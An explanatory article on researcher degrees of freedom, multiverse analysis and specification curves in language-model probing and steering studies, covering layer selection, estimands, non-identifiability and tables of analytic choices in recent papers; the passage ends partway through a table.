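# Researcher degrees of freedom and multiverse analysis in probing and steering studies

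## Probes, steering vectors and the problem of undisclosed choices

Probing and steering are two ways of studying what goes on inside a language model. A model processes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. In a probing study, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. In a steering study, they change the activations while the model runs and look for a change in its behaviour. Both kinds of study involve many choices (of data, layer, classifier, steering strength or metric) that a competent researcher could have made differently, and the choice of layer alone can determine the conclusion.

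*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested whether a probe can detect when a model overrides the text it was given. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, short biographies that each had one year deliberately altered, and asked it to split them into single factual claims and correct any mistakes. Sometimes the model copied the altered year, and sometimes it restored the true one from memory. To tell these cases apart, Yen used probes trained on a different set of conflicts between text and memory, with one probe per layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the layer 28 probe scored 0.98 and the layer 22 probe scored 0.53.

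*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-3B towards conscientious answers by intervening at three layers at once. The model's probability of giving the conscientious answer was 51.58% with layers 21–23, chosen by an existing selection rule, and 84.86% with layers 33–35, chosen by a variant of the paper's own rule.

The problem is visible only because Yen reported both numbers, as did Nguyen and colleagues. A researcher who had looked only at layer 28 could have truthfully reported a working detector, and one who had looked only at layer 22 could have truthfully reported that the signal does not carry over. The gap is sometimes smaller. Nguyen and colleagues chose the conscientiousness case to illustrate their point, and over all six traits they tested on that model, the same two rules gave 66.20% and 79.71%. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, five ways of picking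 three layers, including random choice, all gave between 84.97% and 85.88%. But a reader who sees one layer and one number cannot tell how much the result depends on the choice of layer.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. For each token, each layer computes an update from that token's vector and those of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) describes the vector as an internal summary of the text so far.

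Researchers can copy this vector out at any layer and any token, so the phrase "the model's activation for this sentence" leaves two choices unstated. Vectors at neighbouring layers tend to be similar because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it.

### How researchers train and score a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, run them through the model, and record one vector h per text. They then fit a weight for each number in the vector. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as

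p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe is linear because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it each text's activations lie.

Published probing methods differ in routine choices that reviewers would be unlikely to reject. Yen took the activation vector at the final token of the prompt and fitted a separate regression at every layer, using 852 training activations. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) instead averages the vectors over all tokens, uses the middle layer, rescales the features, and penalises large weights.

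Researchers score the probe on texts held out from training. The most common metric is AUROC (also called AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

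A high AUROC is weaker evidence than it seems when the test set is small and structured. Yen scored the same 170 claims with 1,000 random directions, which contain no information about conflict. At layer 28, the middle 95% of their AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. The probe's 0.98 is above that range, but the 0.91 reached at another layer would be hard to distinguish from what a random direction can score by chance.

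### How researchers build and apply a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations in order to change behaviour. The simplest way to get one is the mean difference: the average activation with a concept present minus the average with it absent. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, trace the method to Turner and colleagues, who built a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and to Rimsky and colleagues, who averaged over many pairs. In a typical setup each pair shares a multiple-choice question. One copy ends with the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the answer that does not, and the researcher records the activation at the answer letter. With N pairs, the vector at a given layer is

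v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the two activations from pair i. Anything the two copies share, such as the topic of the question, cancels in the subtraction. When the model later answers a new question, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream h at that layer:

h ← h + αv

When the steering coefficient α is 1, the intervention moves the activation by exactly one mean difference. Larger values move it further, and negative values move it away from the behaviour.

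The two formulas don't specify the layer or α, so researchers search for them. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers and five coefficients, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model. They picked the best combination on 50 validation questions and reported accuracy on 50 different test questions. For one behaviour in Gemma-2-9B, a preference for short-term rewards, the share of matching answers rose from 0.24 without steering to 0.98 at the best layer. Sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B changed much less. The unsteered model scored 0.86, compared with 0.88 at the best layer on validation and 0.82 at the layer chosen by a geometric shortcut. Steering therefore seemed to help at one layer and hurt at the other, but these differences amount to one or two answers out of 50 and are probably noise.

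A bad choice of layer can also hide an effect. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that many studies fix one or a few layers for every concept, although the layers that respond vary by concept. Steering can then look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists elsewhere in the model.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists encountered this problem well before anyone probed a language model. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named it researcher degrees of freedom, meaning the choices in collecting, processing and analysing data that a researcher could defensibly have made differently. They reviewed about 30 psychology articles and found that a "too fast" reaction time could mean one among the fastest 2.5% of responses, or one under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. This freedom is dangerous because all of these cut-offs are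 defensible, so a researcher can justify any of them after the fact.

"False-Positive Psychology" set out to prove something impossible to show how far such freedom can go. Researchers had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger (20.1 years against 21.5, p = .040). The students were real and the statistical test was legitimate, but the result alone did not reveal the flexibility behind it.

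They then simulated how much such choices raise the false-positive rate, drawing 15,000 random samples in which no effect existed. A single test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of such samples. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten more observations per group when the first test found nothing significant gave 7.7%, flexible use of gender as a control gave 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four could find a "significant" result in 60.7% of the samples. Simmons and colleagues thought researchers do this without malice, because the right decision is often ambiguous and people who want a result are good at persuading themselves that the decision that produces it was the right one.

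Their simulated researcher still tries several analyses and keeps the best. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that false positives can also be inflated when researchers run only one analysis, as many truthfully say they do. The 5% error rate covers everything a researcher would have done over repeated samples, including analyses that were never run. It therefore holds if the researcher fixed the details of the test before seeing the data, but not if different data would have led to a different test. In their hypothetical example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. The theory could explain a pattern found only among men, who might be more ideological, or only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs one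 comparison in good faith, but would have run a different one if the pattern had appeared in the other group.

The same thing can easily happen with layers. A researcher might plot probe scores by layer, see a peak at layer 17, and recall that middle layers are supposed to carry abstract meaning. The researcher then reports choosing layer 17 for that reason. If the peak had been at layer 27, the researcher could have justified that choice equally well by saying that late layers prepare the output.

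Some recent papers disclose choices of this kind, which lets readers allow for them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of models that correct themselves while being steered, reports testing one model at layers 22 and 34 and keeping layer 22 because more self-correction appeared there. It acknowledges that a similar after-the-fact choice in a second model could bias the results, though that choice came before the main ablation experiments. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) states that its researchers chose the main setting after examining the full sweep.

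### How much selection can inflate a result

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect exists in any of them, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the paper reports only that result and omits the other 19 tests, readers will take the error rate to be 5%.

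The second calculation concerns the choice of layer. A researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers, tests them all on the same 200 items, half positive and half negative, and reports the highest accuracy. Suppose the activations carry no information about the label. Each probe's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the 32 accuracies are independent and approximately normal, the highest is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected value is 50 + 2.07 × 3.5, or about 57%. For a layer chosen in advance, an accuracy that high would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

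Treating the layers as independent overstates the expected maximum score. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so their probes tend to be right by chance on the same items, and the best of 32 correlated scores is less extreme than the best of 32 unrelated ones. If every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum would fall to about 55%, and at 0.9 to about 52%. A larger test set also lowers it, to about 52% with 2,000 items and independent layers.

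Vicidomini measured the effect on a small model with 45 pairs of true and false statements, randomly swapping the labels within pairs, rerunning the entire analysis, including the scan over 29 layers, and recording the best AUROC each time. Over 200 repetitions, the best AUROC averaged 0.588, above the chance level of 0.5, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664. The scan could therefore account for an AUROC of 0.62, but it cannot account for the 0.938 obtained with the real labels.

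How much layer selection inflates a score varies between studies. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models of brain signals rather than language, and compared choosing the layer on the test data with choosing it on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the best-layer score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether the chosen layer beat the model's output layer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), by contrast, the reported layer's AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every concept and language model. This is consistent with Gelman and Loken's view that multiplicity does little harm when effects are large and samples are ample. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) accounted for its sweep of 49 layers by dividing the 5% significance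 threshold by 49. Its weakest headline AUROC, 0.686 on 423 items, passed this stricter test by a wide margin.

The standard remedy is to choose the layer using data that play no part in the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, selecting among 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set. Any probing study can do the same, and it removes the upward bias from the reported score, but the choice of layer still matters just as much. In an earlier version of Yen's analysis, two sensible rules that did not use the target claims both selected layer 20, where the probe scores 0.63. A different rule could have selected layer 28, where it scores 0.98.

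### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers declare a set of defensible specifications, run all of them, and report every result. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, from data to final metric. The method comes from psychology, where its developers wanted to see how much a published finding depended on arbitrary steps in preparing the data.

A specification curve plots the estimates from all the specifications in order of size, with the choices behind each one underneath. Readers can see whether the estimates agree and which choices go with the high and low ones. The method also comes from psychology and related behavioural sciences.

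## Stating the claim before varying the analysis

Estimates on a specification curve can disagree because the analyses produce conflicting results on the same question, or because they produce correct estimates of different things. Only the first kind of disagreement casts doubt on a finding. If half the specifications measured how well a probe detects honesty and the other half measured how much a steering vector changes the model's answers, a wide spread would show only that detecting honesty is different from controlling it.

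An analysis's estimand is the quantity it aims to estimate. A multiverse tests a claim only if all its specifications share the estimand that the claim is about, so researchers need to decide exactly what they are claiming before they vary the analysis. "The model represents honesty," for example, can mean at least four things: that a probe can decode honesty from the activations, that the model uses this information when it answers, that adding some direction makes the answers more or less honest, or that one particular combination of layer, vector and coefficient has that effect.

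### Four claims that sound alike

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims like these using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. For example, a probe might predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. But changing those activations might not affect whether the model refuses, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal.

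Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a concept that they could decode but not use for control. They studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. From 756 pairs of prompts, each contrasting a settled outcome with an open one, they computed a mean-difference direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The direction also separated settled from open outcomes in new prompts written by a different model. They then added this direction while Gemma chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at all five strengths. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, and it rose even when they reversed the direction.

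Walsh and Barkett also got that null result from a single setup, steering at one layer, at the last token, in one model. They showed that steering this way does not control wagers, but claiming that no such direction controls risk-taking would require testing other layers, positions and vectors. A direction that separates examples well can still steer poorly, as *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found in a study of conflicting instructions.

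The claim that a direction can control a behaviour is also different from the claim that the model depends on it. Adding the direction tests the first claim, and removing it tests the second. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which several models answered. Removing it strongly affected the output language in some settings, but did not completely erase the model's representation of the language. When a model holds the same information in several places, adding a direction can change the behaviour even if removing it does not.

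Each claim allows some choices to vary freely and is changed by others:

| Claim | Estimand | Usually incidental | Changes the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the concept | How well a probe separates unseen examples | Random seed, training split, penalty on large weights | Definition of the concept, kind of text, linear or non-linear probe |
| The model uses it | Change in ordinary behaviour when researchers remove or alter the concept's component | Random seed, sample of prompts | Adding a direction instead of removing one, a different behaviour |
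| A direction controls behaviour | Change in behaviour when researchers add the direction | Sample of contrast pairs, wording of test questions | A different behaviour, scoring one token instead of whole answers |
| One setting works | Performance of that exact setting on new cases | Sample of new cases | Layer, vector or coefficient |

Layer is the hardest choice to classify because its role depends on the claim. If the claim is that a probe can decode a concept throughout the middle layers, the choice of layer is incidental and the multiverse should include every middle layer. If the claim is that a probe can decode the concept somewhere in the model, each specification should pick a layer by some rule, and researchers should vary the rule. Yen's probes worked at layer 28 but not at layer 22, which contradicts the claim that the signal carries over at every layer, but not the claim that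 it carries over at some layer.

The choice of metric can also change the question. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, while accuracy also depends on the threshold above which the probe reports the concept as present. If every score drops by the same amount on new texts, the AUROC stays the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold may stop working. This matters to someone who wants to deploy the detector, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the activations hold the information.

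The wording of published papers often leaves unclear how strong a causal claim they are making. In a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by what each method could establish and what the wording asserted. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure fell to 47% when they did not count cases that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit". These percentages are rough, because the sample of papers was not random and seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. The percentages also describe only wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

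### The objection that a multiverse mixes questions

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue that a multiverse fails as a tool for inference when its analyses do not target a coherent estimand. Different questions need not have the same answer, so the spread of results combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the question. A large number of analyses can then look rigorous while hiding a lack of theory. The argument is partly self-criticism, since Gelman helped introduce multiverse analysis under that name in 2016.

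Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed a social science project in which many teams had studied the same data and reached very different results. They concluded that the results differed mainly because the research question was unclear and the teams had interpreted it differently. Once Auspurg and Brüderl specified the question and defined the quantity of interest precisely, the results varied only within a narrow range.

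Auspurg later made a similar criticism of the political scientists Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who had reported large variability in results across a very wide set of models. She argued that many of the models were unjustified. In *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that researchers disagree about what is justified, so narrowing the set risks assuming away the sensitivity the exercise should measure. They added that even within Auspurg's narrower set, over 65% of the estimates of one association were not statistically significant. This reply is weaker than it looks, because estimates can all be insignificant and still agree. They also found that results shifted far more with the outcome measure or the sample than with the control variables, but, as Auspurg argues, changing the outcome measure may well change the question.

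Probing researchers face the same dispute over datasets. One team might train an honesty probe on true and false statements about geography, and another on conversations in which the model is told to lie. If both datasets measure honesty, a disagreement between the probes counts against the claim that the model has a general representation of it. If one measures factual accuracy and the other measures deception, there is no reason to expect the probes to agree. Running more specifications can't settle what the datasets measure. For regressions, Prallon's *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) proposes a "robustness radius", which measures how far the estimands of the robustness checks differ from that of the main analysis while allowing for sampling error. Researchers still have to decide how large a difference is compatible with their claim.

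Rohrer and colleagues think that a multiverse is still valuable for criticism, reflection and teaching. A critic of a published study can include analyses with different estimands in the multiverse if the original researchers might plausibly have tried them. The choice of estimand is then another researcher degree of freedom, and it is fair to show how it could have changed the result.

They are more cautious about using a multiverse to persuade. It worked in a study of birth order and narrow personality traits, where the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference for almost every trait. It failed when one team used specification curves to argue that technology use has only a small association with adolescent well-being. Another team ran its own specification curve on the same datasets, focused on girls and social media, and concluded that the association was substantial.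 The two teams were at least partly asking different questions.

Rohrer and colleagues also warn about an "illusion of probability", in which readers take support from 80% of specifications to mean an 80% chance that the conclusion is true. The two can differ because some specifications may be better than others, and many are near copies that tend to agree. Adding ten more versions of the same probe could raise the percentage without adding much evidence.

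### When one working setting is enough

An engineer might find this irrelevant. Tuning is a normal part of getting a method to work, and a user needs only one layer and one coefficient at which steering succeeds, even if it fails at the other 31 layers.

This is a good defence of an existence claim, such as "some setting makes Gemma-2-9B favour short-term rewards". One confirmed example establishes such a claim, even if other settings fail. The setting that Hundia and colleagues chose from 110 combinations scored 98% on 50 fresh questions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to nearly 100%. The number of combinations they tried does not affect this interval, because the fresh questions were not used to choose the setting. Without fresh data, the defence fails even for an existence claim.

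The interval covers only new questions of the same kind. Joshi and colleagues answer the engineer with examples of methods that worked until conditions changed: edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on a different distribution of texts. They argue that anyone relying on a method for safety needs to know why it works to predict when it will stop working. The engineer could reasonably reply that more testing under realistic conditions would also help, and for a narrow tool that might be enough.

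The defence does not cover general claims about how models represent concepts. If only 3 of the 110 combinations had worked, the tool would be just as useful, but anyone claiming that "the model represents time preference as a direction in its middle layers" would have to explain why the other 107 failed. Researchers who tune until one setting works, and then present the result as a fact about the model's representations, have changed their claim after collecting the evidence.

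### Four ways an explanation can fail

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning it with MRI. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks have a similar problem, and distinguishes four failure modes. A multiverse analysis exposes some of them much better than others.

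Estimation error is the most familiar kind of error. It occurs when the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the method's settings, or when the researcher has run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A multiverse analysis is best at revealing this kind of error, because researchers can vary each of these choices and see how much the estimate changes.

Under misspecification, even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. For instance, if a model encoded a concept along a curve, every linear probe might do badly. A multiverse of linear probes would then show consistently low scores, but not the reason for them. Adding non-linear probes could reveal the reason, but it would also change the question from whether a linear probe can decode the concept to whether any probe can.

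Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates it with a tiny network. The input X is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output still equals X, and concludes that A produces the output. Switching off A gives equally good evidence for B. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 does help, because the output becomes 1, whereas it would be 0 if B alone produced it. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both nodes.

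A multiverse analysis can reveal this failure only if researchers keep the explanations as well as the scores. In the tiny network, the explanations based on A and on B both score perfectly, so a specification curve of scores would be flat and reassuring. Comparing the explanations would expose the conflict, but repeating the switching-off test with more seeds and inputs would never resolve it. If every specification happened to produce the explanation based on A, the researchers would not see the conflict.

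The last failure mode is a mismatch between estimand and claim, such as treating a probe's ability to decode a concept as evidence that the model computes with it. A multiverse analysis cannot reveal this mismatch if every specification shares it. A thousand probes could all decode a concept that the model never uses, and their consistency would make the mistaken claim look stronger. *The Dead Salmons* recommends other checks for this problem, including comparison with networks with random weights.

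### Different steering vectors, similar effects

Non-identifiability also affects steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot single out one steering vector as the correct one. Their proof starts from a linear approximation. When researchers add a small multiple α of a vector v, the model's logits (the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities) change by approximately

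Δo ≈ αJv

where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each activation affects each logit. Now suppose that some direction u has no effect on the logits, so that Ju = 0. Then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u steers the model exactly as v does. The same is true for any multiple of u, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction that has no effect on the model's output. Because J changes from prompt to prompt, the same direction must have no effect for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary across 200 prompts, which does not test this directly. They found that about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B accounted for nearly all the variation, but a direction in which activations rarely vary could still strongly affect the output.

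Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait they built one vector from the mean difference and another from the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. They compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The values ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, so the vectors pointed in very different directions. Yet when classifiers scored the steered text for the trait, the two vectors' average scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is weaker evidence that the vectors have equivalent effects than it may seem, because two vectors that barely affected the trait would also produce similar scores, though Venkatesh and Kurapath report that steering did reliably shift behaviour in general.

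The logit results are less clear. In Qwen, after steering with v, adding an equally long random vector at right angles to v changed the logits about as much as steering with v had. For formality, the distances were 40.9 and 43.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, dividing the change from adding the random vector to v by the change from replacing v with a random vector. In Qwen, the ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. But two equally long vectors at right angles are √2 times as far apart as either is long, so a network that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The Qwen results therefore give no evidence that the model ignores any directions. Llama's lower ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, suggest that v affects its logits more than a random vector does, but they don't suggest that random vectors have no effect.

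In another test, adding a vector at right angles shifted the truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this shift to noisy classifiers, but it may equally mean that the vectors were not equivalent for those traits. The experiments support a more modest conclusion than the theorem: quite different vectors can produce similar scores on a chosen trait, even when they change the model's output in other ways.

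In a multiverse analysis, two specifications can produce different steering vectors that have similar effects on the model. If the vectors are at right angles, researchers testing a claim about control should still apply both and compare the model's behavior. Their low cosine similarity matters directly only if the claim is that the model represents the concept along one particular direction.

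## How many choices probing and steering papers make

Once researchers have decided what they are claiming, they can list the choices that the claim leaves open. A typical probing study involves at least twelve choices, from labelling the data to picking a baseline, and so does a typical steering study. If each choice had only two defensible options, either kind of study would allow at least 2¹², or 4,096, specifications.

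### From labels to baseline in a probing study

A probing study starts with labelled texts, whose labels can come from people, known facts, the model's behaviour, or a rule that generates the examples. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used a rule to test whether models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely probable ones. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and labelled them grammatical, then inserted, deleted or shuffled words to make copies, which they labelled ungrammatical. Some of these labels are wrong. When the language model Claude Opus 4.6 judged 5,000 sentences of each kind, it accepted about 94% of the originals and 6% of the altered copies.

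In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same direction in a model's activations marks truth across many kinds of statement. To collect examples of sycophantic lying, they asked a model science questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They labelled the response a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. They could have counted every agreement with the expert as a lie, but that would have included cases where the model didn't know the answer.

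The choice of contrast texts matters as well as the choice of labels. A researcher can make "Paris is the capital of France" false by adding "not" or by replacing Paris with Berlin. If every false statement contained "not", a probe could score well just by detecting that word, so Ying and colleagues mixed several kinds of negation.

Chat models expect text in a template that marks who is speaking, so researchers must choose whether to present a statement as the user's message, the model's reply, or plain text with no template. Ying and colleagues presented most of their statements as the model's reply to a request for a fact. Wang and colleagues avoided the choice by using base models, which have had no training in conversation.

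Researchers then split the data into training and test sets. A random split can put a statement in one set and its negation in the other, which makes the test easier than it looks. Researchers can keep such pairs together, rotate the test set through the data (cross-validation), or test on a separate dataset.

Researchers choosing a layer also have to choose which layers to try, since storing activations from every layer of a large model takes a lot of space. For each text, researchers can use the activation at the last token, average over all tokens, or treat every token as a separate training example. In these models, only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, though that token is often a full stop.

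Many researchers rescale each dimension of the activations to have the same mean and spread. Rescaling affects the result because the penalty on large weights (regularisation) depends on the scale of the inputs. Researchers also try different ranges of penalty strength. Ying and colleagues tried six strengths, with the largest ten billion times the smallest, while Wang and colleagues tried eight, with the largest 128 times the smallest.

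Besides logistic regression, common types of linear probe include the mean difference and linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the mean difference for how activations vary within each class. Ying and colleagues compared their design with three earlier ones for detecting truth:

| Design | Probe type | Tokens used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Logistic regression, penalty 1 | All |
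| Marks and Tegmark | Mean difference | Last |
| Burns and colleagues | A method that needs no labels | Last |
| Ying and colleagues | Logistic regression, penalty 10⁻⁴ | Average |

No two of the four designs match, and the training data differed too.

Researchers also need a rule for choosing the final probe. They might keep the one that scores highest on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, or the one that transfers best to other kinds. The first rule favours probes that fit one dataset closely, and the second favours probes that detect something more general.

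The metric can be AUROC, accuracy at a fixed threshold, or pair accuracy, which is the share of matched pairs in which the probe gives the correct member the higher score. Pair accuracy is usually higher because it compares each sentence only with its near copy. On one English benchmark, a probe from Wang and colleagues scored 0.88 by pair accuracy and 0.79 by AUROC.

Finally, the score needs a baseline. Guessing is the weakest. Stronger ones include a classifier that sees only the text, a probe trained on shuffled labels, and the model's answer when asked directly. Wang and colleagues mainly compared their probe with the probability the model assigned to each sentence, to see whether the activations held anything beyond that probability.

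### From contrast prompts to baseline in a steering study

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt. For personality traits, they used the Persona Vectors procedure, in which a language model writes five instructions that encourage a trait, five that discourage it, and a set of questions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* follows the same procedure but with different numbers of questions and answers. Heyman and Vandeputte used 20 training questions and sampled ten answers to each prompt, which gave 1,000 answers for each side of a trait before they filtered out bad ones. The other paper used 100 questions with one answer per prompt, which gave 500 pairs.

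Researchers can extract activations at the last token of the prompt, which captures the model's state before it writes anything, or average them over the answer, which captures the trait as the model expresses it.

The estimator turns these activations into a vector. With a mean difference, a few pairs with unusually large differences can dominate the result. Researchers can prevent this by scaling every difference to the same length before averaging, or by averaging only the pairs that roughly agree. Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained vectors, either to make the prompted answers more likely or to reproduce the activations the prompt caused.

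Researchers can add the vector to one layer, several layers or all of them. They also choose whether to rescale it, which changes the effect of the coefficient. A coefficient of 2 adds a raw mean difference twice, but if the vector is scaled to length 1, the same coefficient moves the activation by two units, which could be a large or a negligible change depending on the model and layer. Coefficients from different papers are therefore not comparable unless both papers report how they scaled the vector.

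Some researchers fix the steering coefficient in advance, and others try a grid of values or raise it until the text starts to deteriorate. Researchers also choose whether to steer the last token of the prompt, every token of the answer, or both the question and the answer. Most apply the same strength to each token they steer. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so they let the strength vary by token.

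The model then produces an answer, using either greedy decoding or sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so each question normally gets one answer. Sampling gives a range of answers, which shows how consistently the vector works but adds noise.

Researchers may measure the outcome with a probability, a rule-based check or a score from another language model acting as a judge. Since strong steering can turn the answer into nonsense, they often also measure coherence, and they combine the two scores in different ways. Suppose setting A scores 100 for the trait and 50 for coherence, while setting B scores 75 and 74. Averaging the scores puts A ahead, 75 to 74.5, but multiplying them and dividing by 100 puts B ahead, 55.5 to 50. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses the average for its main results and the product when it compares judges.

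Alternatively, researchers can set a coherence limit and measure how strongly a method expresses the trait at that level. Heyman and Vandeputte used two limits, a fixed score of 80 out of 100 and the coherence that prompting achieved. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mean-difference vector's trait score was 74.8 at the fixed limit and 34.8 at the prompting limit.

The baseline might be the unsteered model, a random vector of the same length, or a prompt that asks for the behaviour. Researchers who test five prompts can also choose whether to report the average result or the best one.

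### How four papers handled these choices

The next four tables show how each paper handled its twelve choices in its main experiment. That experiment is the set of truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B for Ying and colleagues and the steering of personality traits for Heyman and Vandeputte.

An alternative counts as tried if the researchers say they ran it on the same task. It counts as reported if they give its result as a number or a plot, and as partly reported if they do so for only some options or data. Any stated reason counts, including "it scored best" or "an earlier paper used it". No second coder checked the entries, and some are debatable. The researchers may have tried more alternatives than they disclosed. The four papers are a small, illustrative sample, so the totals do not estimate how common any practice is in the literature.

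Ying and colleagues (probing for truth):

| Choice | Option used | Alternatives tried | Reported? | Reason given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | True or false; for sycophancy, whether the model switched its answer | None | – | Yes: separates lying from error |
| Contrast texts | Five kinds of truth, two new sets of lies, earlier benchmarks | Two ways of filtering the sycophancy examples | Yes | Yes: data quality |
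| Chat template | Statement as the model's reply | None | – | No |
| Split | Five-fold cross-validation | None | – | No |
| Layer | 33 | Other layers, at intervals of five | Yes | Scored best |
| Token position | Average | Last token; all tokens separately | Yes | Scored best |
| Scaling | Not stated | With and without | No | No |
| Probe type | Logistic regression | Mean difference; linear discriminant analysis | Yes | Scored best |
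| Regularisation | 10⁻⁴ | Five other strengths | Partly | Scored best |
| Selection rule | Best average transfer between kinds of truth | None | – | No |
| Metric | AUROC | None | – | No |
| Baseline | Probes from earlier papers | None | – | No |

Wang and colleagues (probing for grammaticality):

| Choice | Option used | Alternatives tried | Reported? | Reason given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Originals grammatical, altered copies not | Labels from an existing benchmark | Yes | Yes: saves curated data for testing |
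| Contrast texts | English news and books | Training sets in six other languages | Partly | Earlier papers, for the alterations |
| Chat template | None (base models) | None | – | Yes: chat training alters probabilities |
| Split | 80% training, 20% development, separate test sets | None | – | Yes, for the test sets |
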